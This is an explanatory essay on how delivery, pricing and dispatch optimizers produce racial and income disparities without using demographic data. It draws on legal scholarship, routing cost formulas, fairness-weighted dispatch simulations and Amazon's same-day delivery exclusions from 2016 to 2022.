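# Proxy discrimination by routing, pricing and allocation systems that use no demographic data

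## Why leaving race out of the inputs does not keep it out of the results

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe Dutch insurers that charged drivers extra when their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An insurer can apply that rule without knowing anyone's ethnicity or income, but one group can still pay higher premiums than another if the two groups live in different kinds of buildings.

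Companies and public bodies use software to choose delivery areas, dispatch drivers, set prices and allocate services. Most of these systems hold no demographic data, but their results can still differ by race and income. People often call this proxy discrimination, after one explanation of it, in which a permitted variable, such as a ZIP code, stands in for a protected attribute. That explanation fits only some cases. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law restricts decisions. A *proxy* is any permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. A *disparity* is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is lawful, so finding one does not by itself establish proxy discrimination.

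### What an optimizer does

An optimizer is a program that compares possible decisions and returns the one with the best score. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as orders served, profit or cost. The *inputs* are the facts and estimates used to calculate the score, the *constraints* are limits that any decision must satisfy, and the *decision* is the option the program returns.

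Take an invented grocery company that has to choose which neighborhoods get same-day delivery. For each neighborhood i it has an estimate of weekly orders nᵢ, the weekly cost cᵢ of driving there, and the driver hours hᵢ that this takes. It earns m on each order and has H driver hours in all. With xᵢ = 1 for a neighborhood it serves and xᵢ = 0 for one it leaves out, the company's problem is to

maximize Σ xᵢ(m·nᵢ − cᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢhᵢ ≤ H.

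A system that scores plans only by profit does not consider race, so a plan's score does not depend on the race of the people in the neighborhoods it leaves out. A plan that skips every Black neighborhood in the city ties with any other plan that earns the same profit, and ranks above any plan that earns one dollar less.

Some inputs are measurements, like driving distance. Others, like next month's orders, are predictions from a model the company has fitted to past records. A racial pattern can enter through a prediction that relies on a proxy for race, or through an accurate number that differs between Black and white neighborhoods. It can also enter through the choice of what to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people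 may live farther from work, so that traffic and bad public transport make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition puts them at a disadvantage even where they do better work.

### Redundant encoding

Deleting the race column, a precaution computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, often leaves information about race redundantly encoded in other variables. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the standard account in law of why this precaution falls short. Given enough variables, a fitted model will reflect how far group membership matters to the outcome, whether or not membership is an input.

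Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence of which group a person belongs to. Suppose 25 facts about a person are each 1.2 times as common in group A as in group B. If the facts are statistically independent, these ratios multiply, and 1.2 to the power of 25 is about 95. If the odds that the person belonged to group A rather than group B were even at the start, they are now about 95 to 1.

That sum assumes the variables are independent, but real variables overlap. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the idea on the health records of about 5.2 million US patients who had stated their race. They first predicted race from names and addresses, then added more than 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses. The added features improved the predictions little, and individuals' race remained hard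 to predict. This is only one setting, and the baseline already included addresses, so the result offers no reassurance about systems that use them. But it is evidence against assuming that more data always makes predictions of race more accurate. Intuition about which variables reveal race can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

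A ZIP code may be a mediocre predictor of race on average across a metropolitan area but a nearly perfect one in a few places where almost everyone belongs to one group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the online lender Upstart, therefore measures a variable's "proxy capacity" by the region of its values that best predicts race. A flexible model can treat people in that region differently even when the variable reveals little about race elsewhere.

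The harm a proxy does depends on what else is wrong with the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted seven training datasets and tested the resulting models on clean data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, switched some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and varied the strength of the proxies. Removing people did less harm than earlier research had assumed. Combining proxies with falsified outcomes did far more. This makes sense because the false outcomes penalize the group, and the proxies let a model apply that penalty without a race column. Records of past demand can have the same fault if they understate what people in a poorly served area would have ordered.

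### How location came to carry race and income

For a system that routes vans or sets prices by territory, the most important proxy for race is usually the address. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, drew "residential security" maps that graded neighborhoods by investment risk, and it often marked Black neighborhoods as "hazardous", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Most Segregated Cities in America* (2021). Banks and insurers practiced redlining, the refusal to serve largely Black areas, until well after laws barred them from considering race openly. Suburbs added zoning rules against dense and affordable housing, which sorted people by income as well as by race. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, find that Black-white segregation peaked around 1960 and has since fallen below its 1930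 level, but that separation between whole communities, such as a city and its suburbs, now makes up nearly half of what remains. Segregation is usually measured by the dissimilarity index, which is roughly the percentage of one group that would have to move to match the residential pattern of the other. Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, put the average for Black and white residents of US metropolitan areas at 55 in the 2020 census, down from 77 in 1980, with New York, Chicago and Detroit still at about 74. The typical white resident lived in a neighborhood that was 69% white and 9% Black, while the typical Black resident lived in one that was 34% white and 41% Black. Addresses are therefore a good guide to the racial make-up of a delivery zone, even though a single address is a noisy guide to one person's race.

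### Three different things under one name

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, complain that most writing on the subject groups together cases that have little in common except the pattern in the results. Their definition depends on why a variable is useful to whoever uses it. One can use this criterion to separate three situations.

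Race can enter the results through masking, in which somebody who wants to exclude a group picks a neutral-looking variable to hide that intent. Redlining is the classic case. Prince and Schwarcz note that insurance textbooks of the 1950s told underwriters to find out applicants' race and ethnicity, and that later studies found that redlining did not track the risk of the areas it excluded. An employer could do the same today with postal codes or, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, with a combination of car model, neighborhood and birth year that no outsider would recognize as representing an ethnic group.

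Proxy discrimination in the strict sense does not require an intent to discriminate. Prince and Schwarcz define it by two conditions. A neutral practice must fall disproportionately on a protected group, and its usefulness must come at least partly from that disproportionate effect. Masking also meets both conditions, and they treat it as the intentional form. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives an example from insurance, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car accident claims because it predicts gender. An insurer whose model used this variable might not know why it was predictive.

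In the longer article's harder example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are gene variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have such a variant in the family, so the insurer is using a proxy for genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz argue that it is probably not using a proxy for race, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race. The definition therefore probably leaves out the racial disparity in this example, even though most of the customers charged more are Black.

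In principle, adding the protected attribute to a model can show whether another variable is acting as a proxy for it. Suppose a pricing model without race sets one ZIP code's price $100 a year above another's. If the gap shrinks to $40 once race is added, then $60 of it came from the ZIP code standing in for race. If the gap stays at $100, the ZIP code was measuring something else. Statisticians call the $60 omitted variable bias, and insurance mathematicians have turned the idea into formal definitions of proxy discrimination.

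Sharma objects that the test lets a variable count as a proxy for one prediction task and not for another, and that it ignores how much the variable reveals about group membership in general. That is true, but measuring this general proxy capacity only helps identify variables to investigate. It cannot show why a variable predicts. In a segregated city, distance to a warehouse may reveal a great deal about race and still be in the model purely because fuel and drivers' time cost money. Sharma allows for such cases by leaving room for judgment, as with credit scores, which clearly differ between demographic groups but which lenders have reviewed and accepted anyway.

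A system can produce a racial disparity by using a variable that matters in its own right, such as distance to a warehouse. A 20-kilometer delivery trip costs the same whatever the customer's race. If Black neighborhoods are farther from the warehouse, an optimizer that minimizes cost will serve them less, even if race predicts nothing more once distance is known.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that models will "inevitably" find proxies for a forbidden trait when the trait predicts the outcome in a way no permitted data can capture directly. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease, since nothing else predicts the disease as well. Sex in car insurance is a weaker example. It predicts claims partly because young women drive more carefully, and insurers have had trouble measuring care, though devices that record sudden braking are changing that. When the forbidden trait is only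 a rough guide to something measurable, a proxy for it stops being useful once the measurement is in the data. An employer that needs tall workers gains nothing from guessing applicants' sex once it has their heights. Likewise, a routing system that has distances to the meter gains nothing from a proxy for distance. This is less clear for demand, because a forecast of orders may lack data on, say, car ownership or how many residents have heard of the service. The weight on ZIP code may then partly reflect a racial difference.

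Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system's inputs measure something relevant or merely stand in for race. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) illustrates this problem with a mock court opinion set in the animal city of the film *Zootopia*. An algorithm scores police applicants using factors that predict success on the job but also correlate with species. The fictional court has no evidence on whether the factors measure ability or merely identify species in a population where ability is unevenly distributed. Disputes over real systems, including Amazon's delivery areas, tend to start with the same uncertainty because outsiders have a map of the results but no access to the model.

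The answer matters for assigning blame and even more for choosing a remedy. Masking is done by someone who means to exclude a group, so the remedy is to catch and stop that person. Strict proxy discrimination may involve no such person, and deleting the offending variable tends to fail because a refitted model can shift the weight to the next-best proxy. Better direct measurements help, and so does estimating the model with the protected attribute included and then removing that attribute's contribution. Neither helps in the warehouse case, where every input is already accurate. There the company has to change the objective, add a constraint such as a minimum level of service, or build another depot, all of which cost somebody money.

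The warehouse case is still open to blame. The distance is real, but people chose the site, perhaps to be near customers whom earlier segregation had put there. Counting only profit was also a choice. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a law aims to prevent particular outcomes for a group, how those outcomes came about is secondary. A resident who cannot get a delivery would probably agree, but courts and regulators do not always take that view.

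### Why income needs separate treatment

Income is usually not a protected attribute. Most discrimination statutes cover a list of characteristics such as skin colour, and Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that unequal treatment on other grounds can fall outside them even when it reinforces social inequality. There are exceptions. Prince and Schwarcz, for example, say that US insurers are generally prohibited from using policyholders' income. But a disparity by income alone will often give a customer no legal claim, so a shop that sends its vans where people spend more does not need to use a proxy to conceal this.

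Income also affects the objective more directly than race does. It influences how much people order and what they will pay, so tracking it can help a model maximize revenue even when the model has good data on everything else. Whether a given variable is predictive because it stands in for income still has to be tested. A 2017 study that Schwarcz co-wrote, and that Prince and Schwarcz cite, found that one car insurer's credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income, even though people with low incomes have lower credit scores on average and might be quicker to claim for small losses.

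Segregation by race and segregation by income can move in opposite directions. Boston Indicators, a research center at the Boston Foundation, reported in August 2025 that Greater Boston had become less segregated by race and more segregated by income. In such a region, a service that follows purchasing power could grow more unequal between rich and poor areas while the racial gap narrowed. If the gap in service between Black and white neighborhoods disappears when an analyst compares those of equal income, income may account for the gap, but Black residents as a group still get less service.

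## How route and dispatch optimizers underserve areas with few or distant orders

The hypothetical grocery company in the previous section had an estimate of the cost of driving to each neighborhood. That cost depends mostly on how close together the orders are and how far they are from the depot. A formula from 1959 approximates it well enough to show where an optimizer with accurate data will and will not send its vans.

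### What a stop costs

Suppose a van has to visit n addresses scattered at random over an area A. When n is large, the shortest round trip through all of them has a length of about

L ≈ β√(nA).

The exact value of the constant β is unknown. Dong and Cao (2026) prove in *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* that it lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810, and they report that numerical studies put it at about 0.7124.

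The square root comes from simple geometry. If four times as many addresses are packed into the same area, the typical gap between neighbors halves. The van drives four times as many legs, each half as long, so its route only doubles. Dividing the route by the number of stops gives the distance per stop,

L/n ≈ β/√δ,

where δ = n/A is the order density. At 25 orders per square kilometer, a stop costs about 0.14 km of driving. At 4 orders per square kilometer it costs about 0.36 km, or two and a half times as much.

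The formula assumes straight-line travel and many stops. *Traveling salesman problem with time slots* (2023) finds that it is less accurate in long, narrow areas and when there are few stops, in which case it tends to underestimate the route's length. Sparse districts have few stops, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider than these figures show.

The van also has to get to the district and back. Daganzo (1984), in *The Distance Traveled to Visit N Points*, developed a formula for fleets that work from a depot and can make only a limited number of stops per vehicle. In a simplified version, a district r kilometers from the depot, where the van makes C stops on one trip, costs

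2r/C + β/√δ

kilometers per stop. Low order density now counts twice, because the stops are farther apart and because fewer of them share the trip from the depot. Take two districts of 2 square kilometers, both 6 km from the depot. The first has 50 orders and the second has 8. The 12 km of driving there and back adds 0.24 km to each stop in the first district and 1.5 km to each stop in the second, for totals of 0.38 km and 1.86 km.

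Drivers also spend time at the door, which takes equally long everywhere and so reduces the relative difference between the districts. At 30 km/h and three minutes per delivery, the wider spacing alone would make a stop in the sparse district take only about 13% longer. With the trip from the depot included, it takes nearly 1.8 times as long. So most of the sparse district's disadvantage in this example comes from dividing the depot trip among too few orders.

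Once a van is going to a district, one more order there adds little distance. Under the formula, the extra distance is half the average distance per stop, or about 0.18 km in the sparse district, because stops get closer together as their number grows. Starting service in a district can therefore be expensive even when serving it well adds little to the cost.

### From a cost gradient to a map

Delivery costs change gradually across a city, but a company usually either delivers to an address or doesn't. Suppose a company serves only districts where the cost per stop is below a cutoff. The table applies two cutoffs to four invented districts, each covering 2 square kilometers and served by one van trip a day.

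| District | Orders per km² | Distance from depot | Driving per stop | Cutoff at 1 km | Cutoff at 0.8 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 6 km | 0.38 km | served | served |
| B | 25 | 15 km | 0.74 km | served | served |
| C | 4 | 2 km | 0.86 km | served | not served |
| D | 4 | 6 km | 1.86 km | not served | not served |

District C is the closest to the depot but loses service at the stricter cutoff, while B, more than seven times as far away, keeps it. The two differ by only 0.12 km per stop. This can happen without anyone explicitly choosing a cutoff. If driver hours are limited, the optimizer fills them with districts roughly in order of earnings per hour, and the last district to fit sets the cutoff.

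In *Who Has Access to E-Commerce and When?*, Banerjee, Erera and colleagues (2022) used the square-root formula to choose a same-day delivery area that maximizes the number of orders served per day from a depot in Glendale, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Their model assumes the same order density everywhere, so customers differ only in their distance from the depot. With two vans making one trip each, the best plan accepts orders from 186 square miles until 10:39 a.m., then from only the inner 102 square miles until 1:06 p.m. In simulations using real driving times, this plan served an average of 111.45 orders per day, compared with a predicted 111.50, though the researchers had to fit the formula's constant to each plan.

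A plan that gives every customer the same deadline covers only 151 square miles and serves about 2.5% fewer orders than the plan with unequal deadlines. The unequal plan reaches about 23% more potential customers, but 45% of the customers it reaches must order nearly two and a half hours earlier than the rest. A rule requiring equal treatment of everyone in the service area can therefore shrink the area, and a comparison of the people inside it leaves out those who lost service.

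In the same study, the best plan for three vans extended the outer boundary to enclose about 246 square miles. Banerjee and colleagues then capped the area at 190 because the formula was breaking down near unpopulated nature preserves. Predicted orders fell by only 0.5%. Since the two plans score almost equally on the model's objective, a small cost that the model left out could easily make dropping those 56 square miles the better choice.

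### Crowded districts with few orders

Order density is population density multiplied by the share of residents who subscribe to the service and by how often each subscriber orders, so a densely populated area can still have few orders. For example, a poor district with 8,000 residents per square kilometer, of whom 5% subscribe and order once every 100 days, would produce 4 orders per square kilometer per day. A richer district with half the population density, where 25% subscribe and order every 40 days, would produce 25.

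Income, and race where it is correlated with income, can affect a route plan through order density, even when the data contain no errors. A membership fee, a minimum order or a lack of interest in what the shop sells would each lower the subscription rate, and with it the density of orders. A history of poor service would do the same, in which case the company has partly caused the low density itself.

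### A simulation of two regions

*Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) provides the most direct test of this mechanism, using a simulation. The simulation includes two sources of disadvantage, few subscribers and long distances, both taken from the reasons Amazon had given for leaving some neighborhoods out of its same-day service.

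In the simulation, about 500 customers a day ask for delivery between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. A dispatcher must accept or refuse each request immediately, without knowing what requests will follow, and must deliver accepted orders within four hours. A van cannot change its route after leaving the depot. In the "density" setting, region 1 produces 100 requests a day and region 2 produces 400, with the depot midway between them. In the "distance" setting, both regions produce 250, but the depot is in the middle of region 2.

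The researchers trained the dispatcher by deep Q-learning. A neural network learns, over many simulated days, to estimate how much total reward will follow from each available decision, and the program takes the decision with the highest estimate. This matters for sparse areas because a van sent on a long trip is unavailable for whatever requests come in meanwhile. The objective is

maximize (1 − α) × overall service rate + α × lowest regional service rate.

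The service rate is the share of requests the company accepts and serves. With α = 0, only the total matters. Raising α gives more weight to the region with the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues used the lowest rate rather than the gap between regions because a company could close any gap by serving nobody, which would make every region's rate zero.

Training the network directly on these rates worked poorly because a single refusal could change a region's rate substantially early in the day but hardly at all by the afternoon, so the network got little feedback on later decisions. The researchers replaced the rates with a fixed reward for each accepted order and a bonus for orders from whichever region was behind. At α = 0.5 in the density setting, an order from region 1 is worth six times an ordinary order while region 1 is behind.

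| Setting | Vans | Service rates at α = 0 (region 1 / region 2) | Service rates at α = 0.5 (region 1 / region 2) | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 3 | 5% / 62% | 46% / 47% | 6.2% |
| Density | 5 | 59% / 78% | 66% / 71% | 5.8% |
| Distance | 3 | 27% / 66% | 43% / 45% | 5.3% |
| Distance | 5 | 61% / 76% | 66% / 71% | 0.5% |

With three vans and unequal density, the dispatcher that maximized total orders nearly abandoned the sparse region. Setting α to 0.5 brought that region's service rate almost level with the dense region's, but reduced the total number of orders served by 6.2%. Judging by the rounded rates, the sparse region gained about 41 deliveries a day and the dense region lost about 60, so most of the dense region's loss was offset in the total.

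The gap at α = 0 is much smaller with five vans than with three. The service rate in the sparse region rises from 5% to 59% with no change in the objective. The driving each order requires may explain this. Three vans can serve about 250 orders a day, and the dense region alone produces 400 requests, so a trip to the sparse region almost always displaces deliveries that need less driving. Five vans can serve about 370. Once they have taken the easiest requests in the dense region, a trip to the sparse region becomes worthwhile, and each further order on that trip adds little driving.

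Companies also choose the size of their fleet, which *A Newsvendor Model for Last Mile Fleet Sizing* (2026) treats as a trade-off between serving more requests and spending less on vans. A company that makes this choice to maximize profit may well buy too few vans to serve everyone, and in the simulation the shortage mainly affected the sparse or distant region.

The number of orders a company must give up to close the gap also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues tried capping each region's acceptance rate at the same level. In the density setting with three vans, this gave both regions a 28% acceptance rate but served only 140 orders a day, against 233 for the trained policy at α = 0.5. Reserving one or two of the three vans for region 1 served even fewer. Unlike the neural network, these simple rules did not look ahead to later requests, so the comparison overstates how many orders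 must be lost to equalize rates, though it does show that a crude fairness rule can leave nearly everyone worse off.

Moving the depot into the sparse region was also an inefficient remedy, because it lengthened the trip to most customers. With α at 0.5, the total was highest when the depot was nearer the dense region. The researchers therefore suggest that a company can compensate for a badly placed depot by changing its dispatching, which is easier than moving the depot.

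The simulated map has no data on race or income, and the customers are random points around the center of each region, so the 5% is not an estimate for any real group. It would create a disparity between groups only if one group lived disproportionately in the sparse region. If 80% of one group's requests came from there and only 10% of another's, the three-van policy would serve about 16% of the first group's requests and 56% of the second's. At α = 0.5, both rates would be between 46% and 47%.

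As in the earlier warehouse example, that would be a disparity but not proxy discrimination in the strict sense. The neural network receives the customer's region as an input, but the region is useful only because it helps predict travel and future orders.

### When refused customers stop ordering

Chen and colleagues also asked whether neglecting a region would eventually hurt the company. They ran two of their trained policies for a simulated year, using the distance setting with five vans, and changed the number of requests from each region at the end of every month by the rule

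new requests = old requests × (1 + service rate − threshold).

The threshold is the service rate that customers expect. Suppose it is 70%. The policy with α = 0 starts by serving one region at 61% and another at 76%, so after the first month requests fall by 9% in the first region and rise by 6% in the second. The policy with α = 0.5 starts at 66% and 71%, so demand changes much more slowly.

At a threshold of 70% or more, the fairer policy was serving more orders by the last month than the policy that ignored fairness. At 60% and 65%, the policy that ignored fairness still served more orders in total, although it was losing customers in the region it served worse. The business case for fairness therefore depends on how demanding customers are, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They also assumed that everyone in a region responds to the regional average, but a customer whose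 orders always arrive may not know or care what that average is.

A longer simulation weakened the business case further. In *To Start Up a Start-Up*, Chen, Ulmer and Thomas (2025) simulated two years of a new delivery company with five vans. Some runs used the same demand rule, and others used one that capped each region's demand. The baseline policy maximized each day's orders without accounting for future demand. A policy trained to develop all regions equally served 7.1% more orders than this baseline, averaged over 33 settings. A policy trained to favor regions that were close to the warehouse or started with more orders served 19.1% more. They note that favoring some regions leaves demand very unbalanced at the end.

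The square-root formula helps explain why a van can serve more orders by concentrating on one region. If driving time is the only limit, the number of orders a van can serve is proportional to the square of its hours, so half the time is enough for only a quarter of the orders. Splitting a day equally between two similar regions would then serve half as many orders as spending it all in one, provided that one region has enough customers to fill the day. Time spent at the door reduces this advantage, and a ceiling on demand can remove it. *To Start Up a Start-Up* likewise finds that investing in every region is worthwhile when the regions are similar and demand in each is limited. Planning further ahead does not reliably improve service to sparse areas, because a company that does so has a reason to neglect them deliberately if demand can keep growing where service is already good.

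### Service by neighborhood in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of dispatching more often measure results by area, though they disagree about what to equalize. *REALISM* (2025), a scheduling framework for cities where several companies rent out shared vehicles such as scooters, measures the share of demand met in each region. In a simulation, changing the framework's fairness measure to aim for equal shares everywhere narrowed the differences between regions and left the average nearly the same.

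*HCRide* (2025), a dispatching method for ride-hailing, measures fairness by waiting times. It gives each region a benchmark wait that gets longer as drivers become scarcer relative to passengers. A passenger's wait counts as fair if it is close to the local benchmark, and a separate measure compares the benchmarks across regions. The second measure is needed because everyone in a suburb with few drivers could wait 20 minutes, and those waits would still count as fair if the local benchmark were also about 20 minutes.

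Where couriers can refuse orders, their choices also affect which areas get served. *LLM-DR* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 delivery riders in Beijing, using language models to accept, bundle or reject offers from a stream of 8,656 real orders. The platform offered each order to the nearest idle riders within a set radius. Service by all four types of rider was concentrated in the same central area. This is only weak evidence of underservice elsewhere, because the riders started where restaurant pickups were most common and the orders may have been concentrated there. But it suggests that outlying orders may also go unserved because riders decline them, even when the dispatch software has not ruled them out.

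Congestion can produce a geographic gap in service even if the company accepts every request. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated fleets of self-driving taxis on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, drawing trips from the cities' taxi records. They divided each trip's travel time by the time for the same trip on empty roads. They subtracted the average ratio for trips of similar length, so that a zone would not look badly served merely because its residents travel farther, and compared the results across taxi zones. The differences between zones grew as traffic increased in all three cities, and were larger when trips were grouped by where they began than by where they ended.

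In Manhattan, under a recent coordination method that plans routes in advance, the average slowdown (travel time divided by empty-road travel time) was 2.44 times as high in the worst zone as in the best. Hu and colleagues built a system that regularly reroutes the most delayed vehicles around recent congestion. It reduced the gap between zones to a ratio of 1.99 and cut the fleet's average slowdown from 3.45 to 2.84. Both could improve together, presumably because the original routes left usable roads empty. The gains in Chicago and San Francisco were much smaller.

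A method designed to be fair to individual vehicles did worse at treating neighborhoods equally. It gave priority at bottlenecks to trips that were running late, without changing their routes, and the ratio between the worst and best zones in Manhattan was 3.42.

All of these taxi trips started at the same moment, as a stress test, so the delays are not forecasts for ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues say they measure operational fairness, not demographic fairness, and they do not report who lives in the slow zones. They also warn that past taxi demand may reflect biased service.

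## Amazon's delivery exclusions, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 two Bloomberg journalists compared Amazon's same-day delivery areas with census data and found that the service often left out Black neighborhoods. Amazon responded that it chose areas by how many subscribers lived there, how close they were to a warehouse, and whether it could find someone to make the deliveries. In 2022 the company stopped sending its own vans to two mostly Black ZIP codes in Washington, DC, citing the safety of its drivers.

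### How Bloomberg measured the gap

The same-day service was then about a year old and was free to members of Prime, Amazon's subscription program. All members paid $99 a year, whether or not the service reached them (MIT Technology Review, 2016). According to Fortune (2016), the parcels could not go through the US postal system, so Amazon used its own drivers and local couriers.

*How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access*, published by Northwestern University's Knight Lab, describes how the analysis began. In November 2015, David Ingold, a graphics journalist, and Spencer Soper, who covered e-commerce, were working on an article about holiday shopping and wanted to know how many people Amazon's service could reach. Ingold, who had been a reporter in Chicago, noticed that Amazon did not deliver to the city's South Side. They published the shopping article and then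 collected more data.

Amazon's website did not display the ZIP codes it served, so shoppers had to enter their own to see whether it qualified. But the page's source code contained the whole list, so the journalists could copy it, and they later wrote a script to check it for changes several times a day. For population data, they used the US Census Bureau's ongoing American Community Survey, which estimates the race and Hispanic origin of the residents of each block group, a subdivision of a census tract.

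Block groups and ZIP codes have different boundaries. Ingold used mapping software to calculate where they overlapped, and from that how many people of each race had access to the service. The usual formula for such a calculation is

residents with access = Σ gⱼ · (aⱼ / Aⱼ),

where gⱼ is the number of people of a given race in block group j, Aⱼ is its area, and aⱼ is the part of that area inside served ZIP codes. One Chicago block group had an estimated 687 Black residents. If 40% of its area had qualified for delivery, the formula would have counted 275 of them as having access. This assumes that people live evenly spread across the block group, which would be wrong if half of it were a park. The assumption matters only where a delivery boundary cuts through a block group, so it should have had little effect on totals for a whole city.

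The survey estimates are also imprecise. The figure of 687 has a margin of error of 389, but errors in different block groups partly cancel out when the estimates are added. For 100 such block groups with independent errors, the total would be 68,700 with a margin of 3,890, or less than 6%. Sampling error of that size could not explain the gaps that Bloomberg reported.

### What the journalists found in six cities

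In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a neighborhood with same-day delivery. Ingold told Knight Lab that 96% of white people in Atlanta had access, which implies that roughly half of Black people there did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Amazon same-day delivery service racist?* reports that Amazon offered the service in the city's mostly white north but not in its mostly Black south. In Chicago, Amazon delivered to the northern neighborhoods and to suburbs such as Evanston but not to the South Side, according to Business Insider's *Some Amazon Prime services seem to exclude many predominantly black zip codes*.

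In New York the service covered Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island. It left out the Bronx, where most residents are Black or Hispanic. Metro reported that it also left out some mostly Black neighborhoods in Queens. In some cities the delivery area extended many miles into the suburbs while skipping ZIP codes inside the city limits.

Readers shared the map of Boston more than any other. Amazon offered same-day delivery to the whole city except the three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, a central neighborhood that was about 59% Black and 15% white. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quotes a resident, a Prime member for three years, who complained that people a 15-minute walk away could get the service. However, Metro reported that Amazon delivered to Mattapan, another Boston neighborhood with a large Black population, so it was not excluding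 every such neighborhood, even in Boston.

### Amazon's explanation and reversal

Amazon denied that race played any part in the exclusions. "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," said Craig Berman, its vice president for global communications. The company said it had relied on the concentration of Prime members in each area, the distance to its warehouses, and its ability to find delivery partners. Berman called Roxbury an "anomaly". Amazon refused Ingold and Soper's request for data on where its Prime members and warehouses were, which would have let them check the company's explanation.

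Bloomberg published its analysis on April 21, 2016, and within five days Amazon had agreed to serve Roxbury. Fortune (2016) reported that the news came about three hours after the mayor's office spoke up. Amazon then promised to cover the Bronx and the South Side. Within weeks, according to The Verge, it had promised to extend the service "very shortly" to every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it operated. It also said it would not start in any new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there.

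In the optimization problem described earlier, the promise about new regions is a constraint that requires Amazon to serve either all of a region's ZIP codes or none. This prevents another exclusion like Roxbury's, but it could also delay service to a whole city if Amazon cannot find a carrier for one part of it.

Amazon reversed itself quickly, which suggests that it could have afforded to serve the excluded neighborhoods all along. Consistent with this, Banerjee and colleagues found that delivery areas of very different sizes can score almost equally well. But Amazon may also have accepted a loss to end the bad publicity.

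### What outsiders could infer

Nobody outside Amazon saw the rule that produced the map. GeekWire noted that Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race to decide where to deliver. Bloomberg's analysis established a large disparity, but that disparity could have come from masking, a proxy for race, or accurate figures on customers and distances.

A simple limit on how far vans would go cannot explain why Amazon left out Roxbury, in Boston. From any warehouse outside Roxbury, the served ZIP codes on the far side of the neighborhood were farther away than Roxbury itself. The cost of driving is not a convincing explanation either. Vans were already delivering on every side of Roxbury, so a program that planned whole routes would have saved little by skipping it.

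A rule that assessed each ZIP code separately could easily have left a gap at Roxbury. GeekWire reported that Amazon drew its delivery maps starting with the ZIP codes where Prime members were most concentrated. If Roxbury's three ZIP codes fell below some minimum number of members and all their neighbors were above it, the rule would produce the map that Bloomberg published. This is a guess, but it would explain how Amazon came to regard Roxbury as an anomaly. The local courier may instead have refused to deliver there, in which case the exclusion resulted from another company's decision.

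The South Side and the Bronx are harder to interpret. Both are large, and without knowing where the warehouses were, an outsider cannot tell whether either area was unusually expensive to reach. Even deliveries to distant suburbs are little evidence about this cost, because a warehouse may have been closer to those suburbs than to the unserved parts of the city.

Amazon withheld data that would have let an analyst compare mostly Black and mostly white ZIP codes with similar numbers of members and similar distances to a warehouse. If the mostly white ones still got the service more often, Amazon's explanation would have been incomplete; otherwise, it would have held up.

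The analysis also did not separate race from income. The census table that Ingold used contains no income data, and many of the excluded neighborhoods were both poor and mostly Black. The $99 fee probably kept membership lower in poor areas of any racial make-up. Comparing neighborhoods with equal incomes would have shown how much of the gap income accounted for.

Soper told Knight Lab that his main lesson was "that there can be bias in data", though Amazon's count of its own paying members was probably quite accurate. *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery*, a post on the map blog The Map Room, makes a better argument. It accepts that customer locations and driving distances determined the exclusions, but says that the demographics behind those data were not racially neutral and that Amazon should have asked why its data looked as they did. The service itself could have been one reason, since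 free same-day delivery encourages people to join Prime.

If membership counts did determine which areas Amazon excluded, the exclusions were probably not proxy discrimination in the strict sense. The number of members in an area helps predict orders whatever the members' race, so its usefulness would not depend on a link between membership and race. This conclusion relies on Amazon's own description of its rule.

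### The exclusion in Washington

The later dispute was about delivery speed, and the evidence is more detailed. Most of it comes from *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's press release announcing its lawsuit. The office says that in June 2022 Amazon stopped using its branded trucks for Prime deliveries in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 and gave the parcels to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service, which it knew were often slower. Amazon itself called this an "exclusion". Smart Cities Dive, citing the court filing, reported that the two ZIP codes cover two-thirds of the part of the District east of the Anacostia River.

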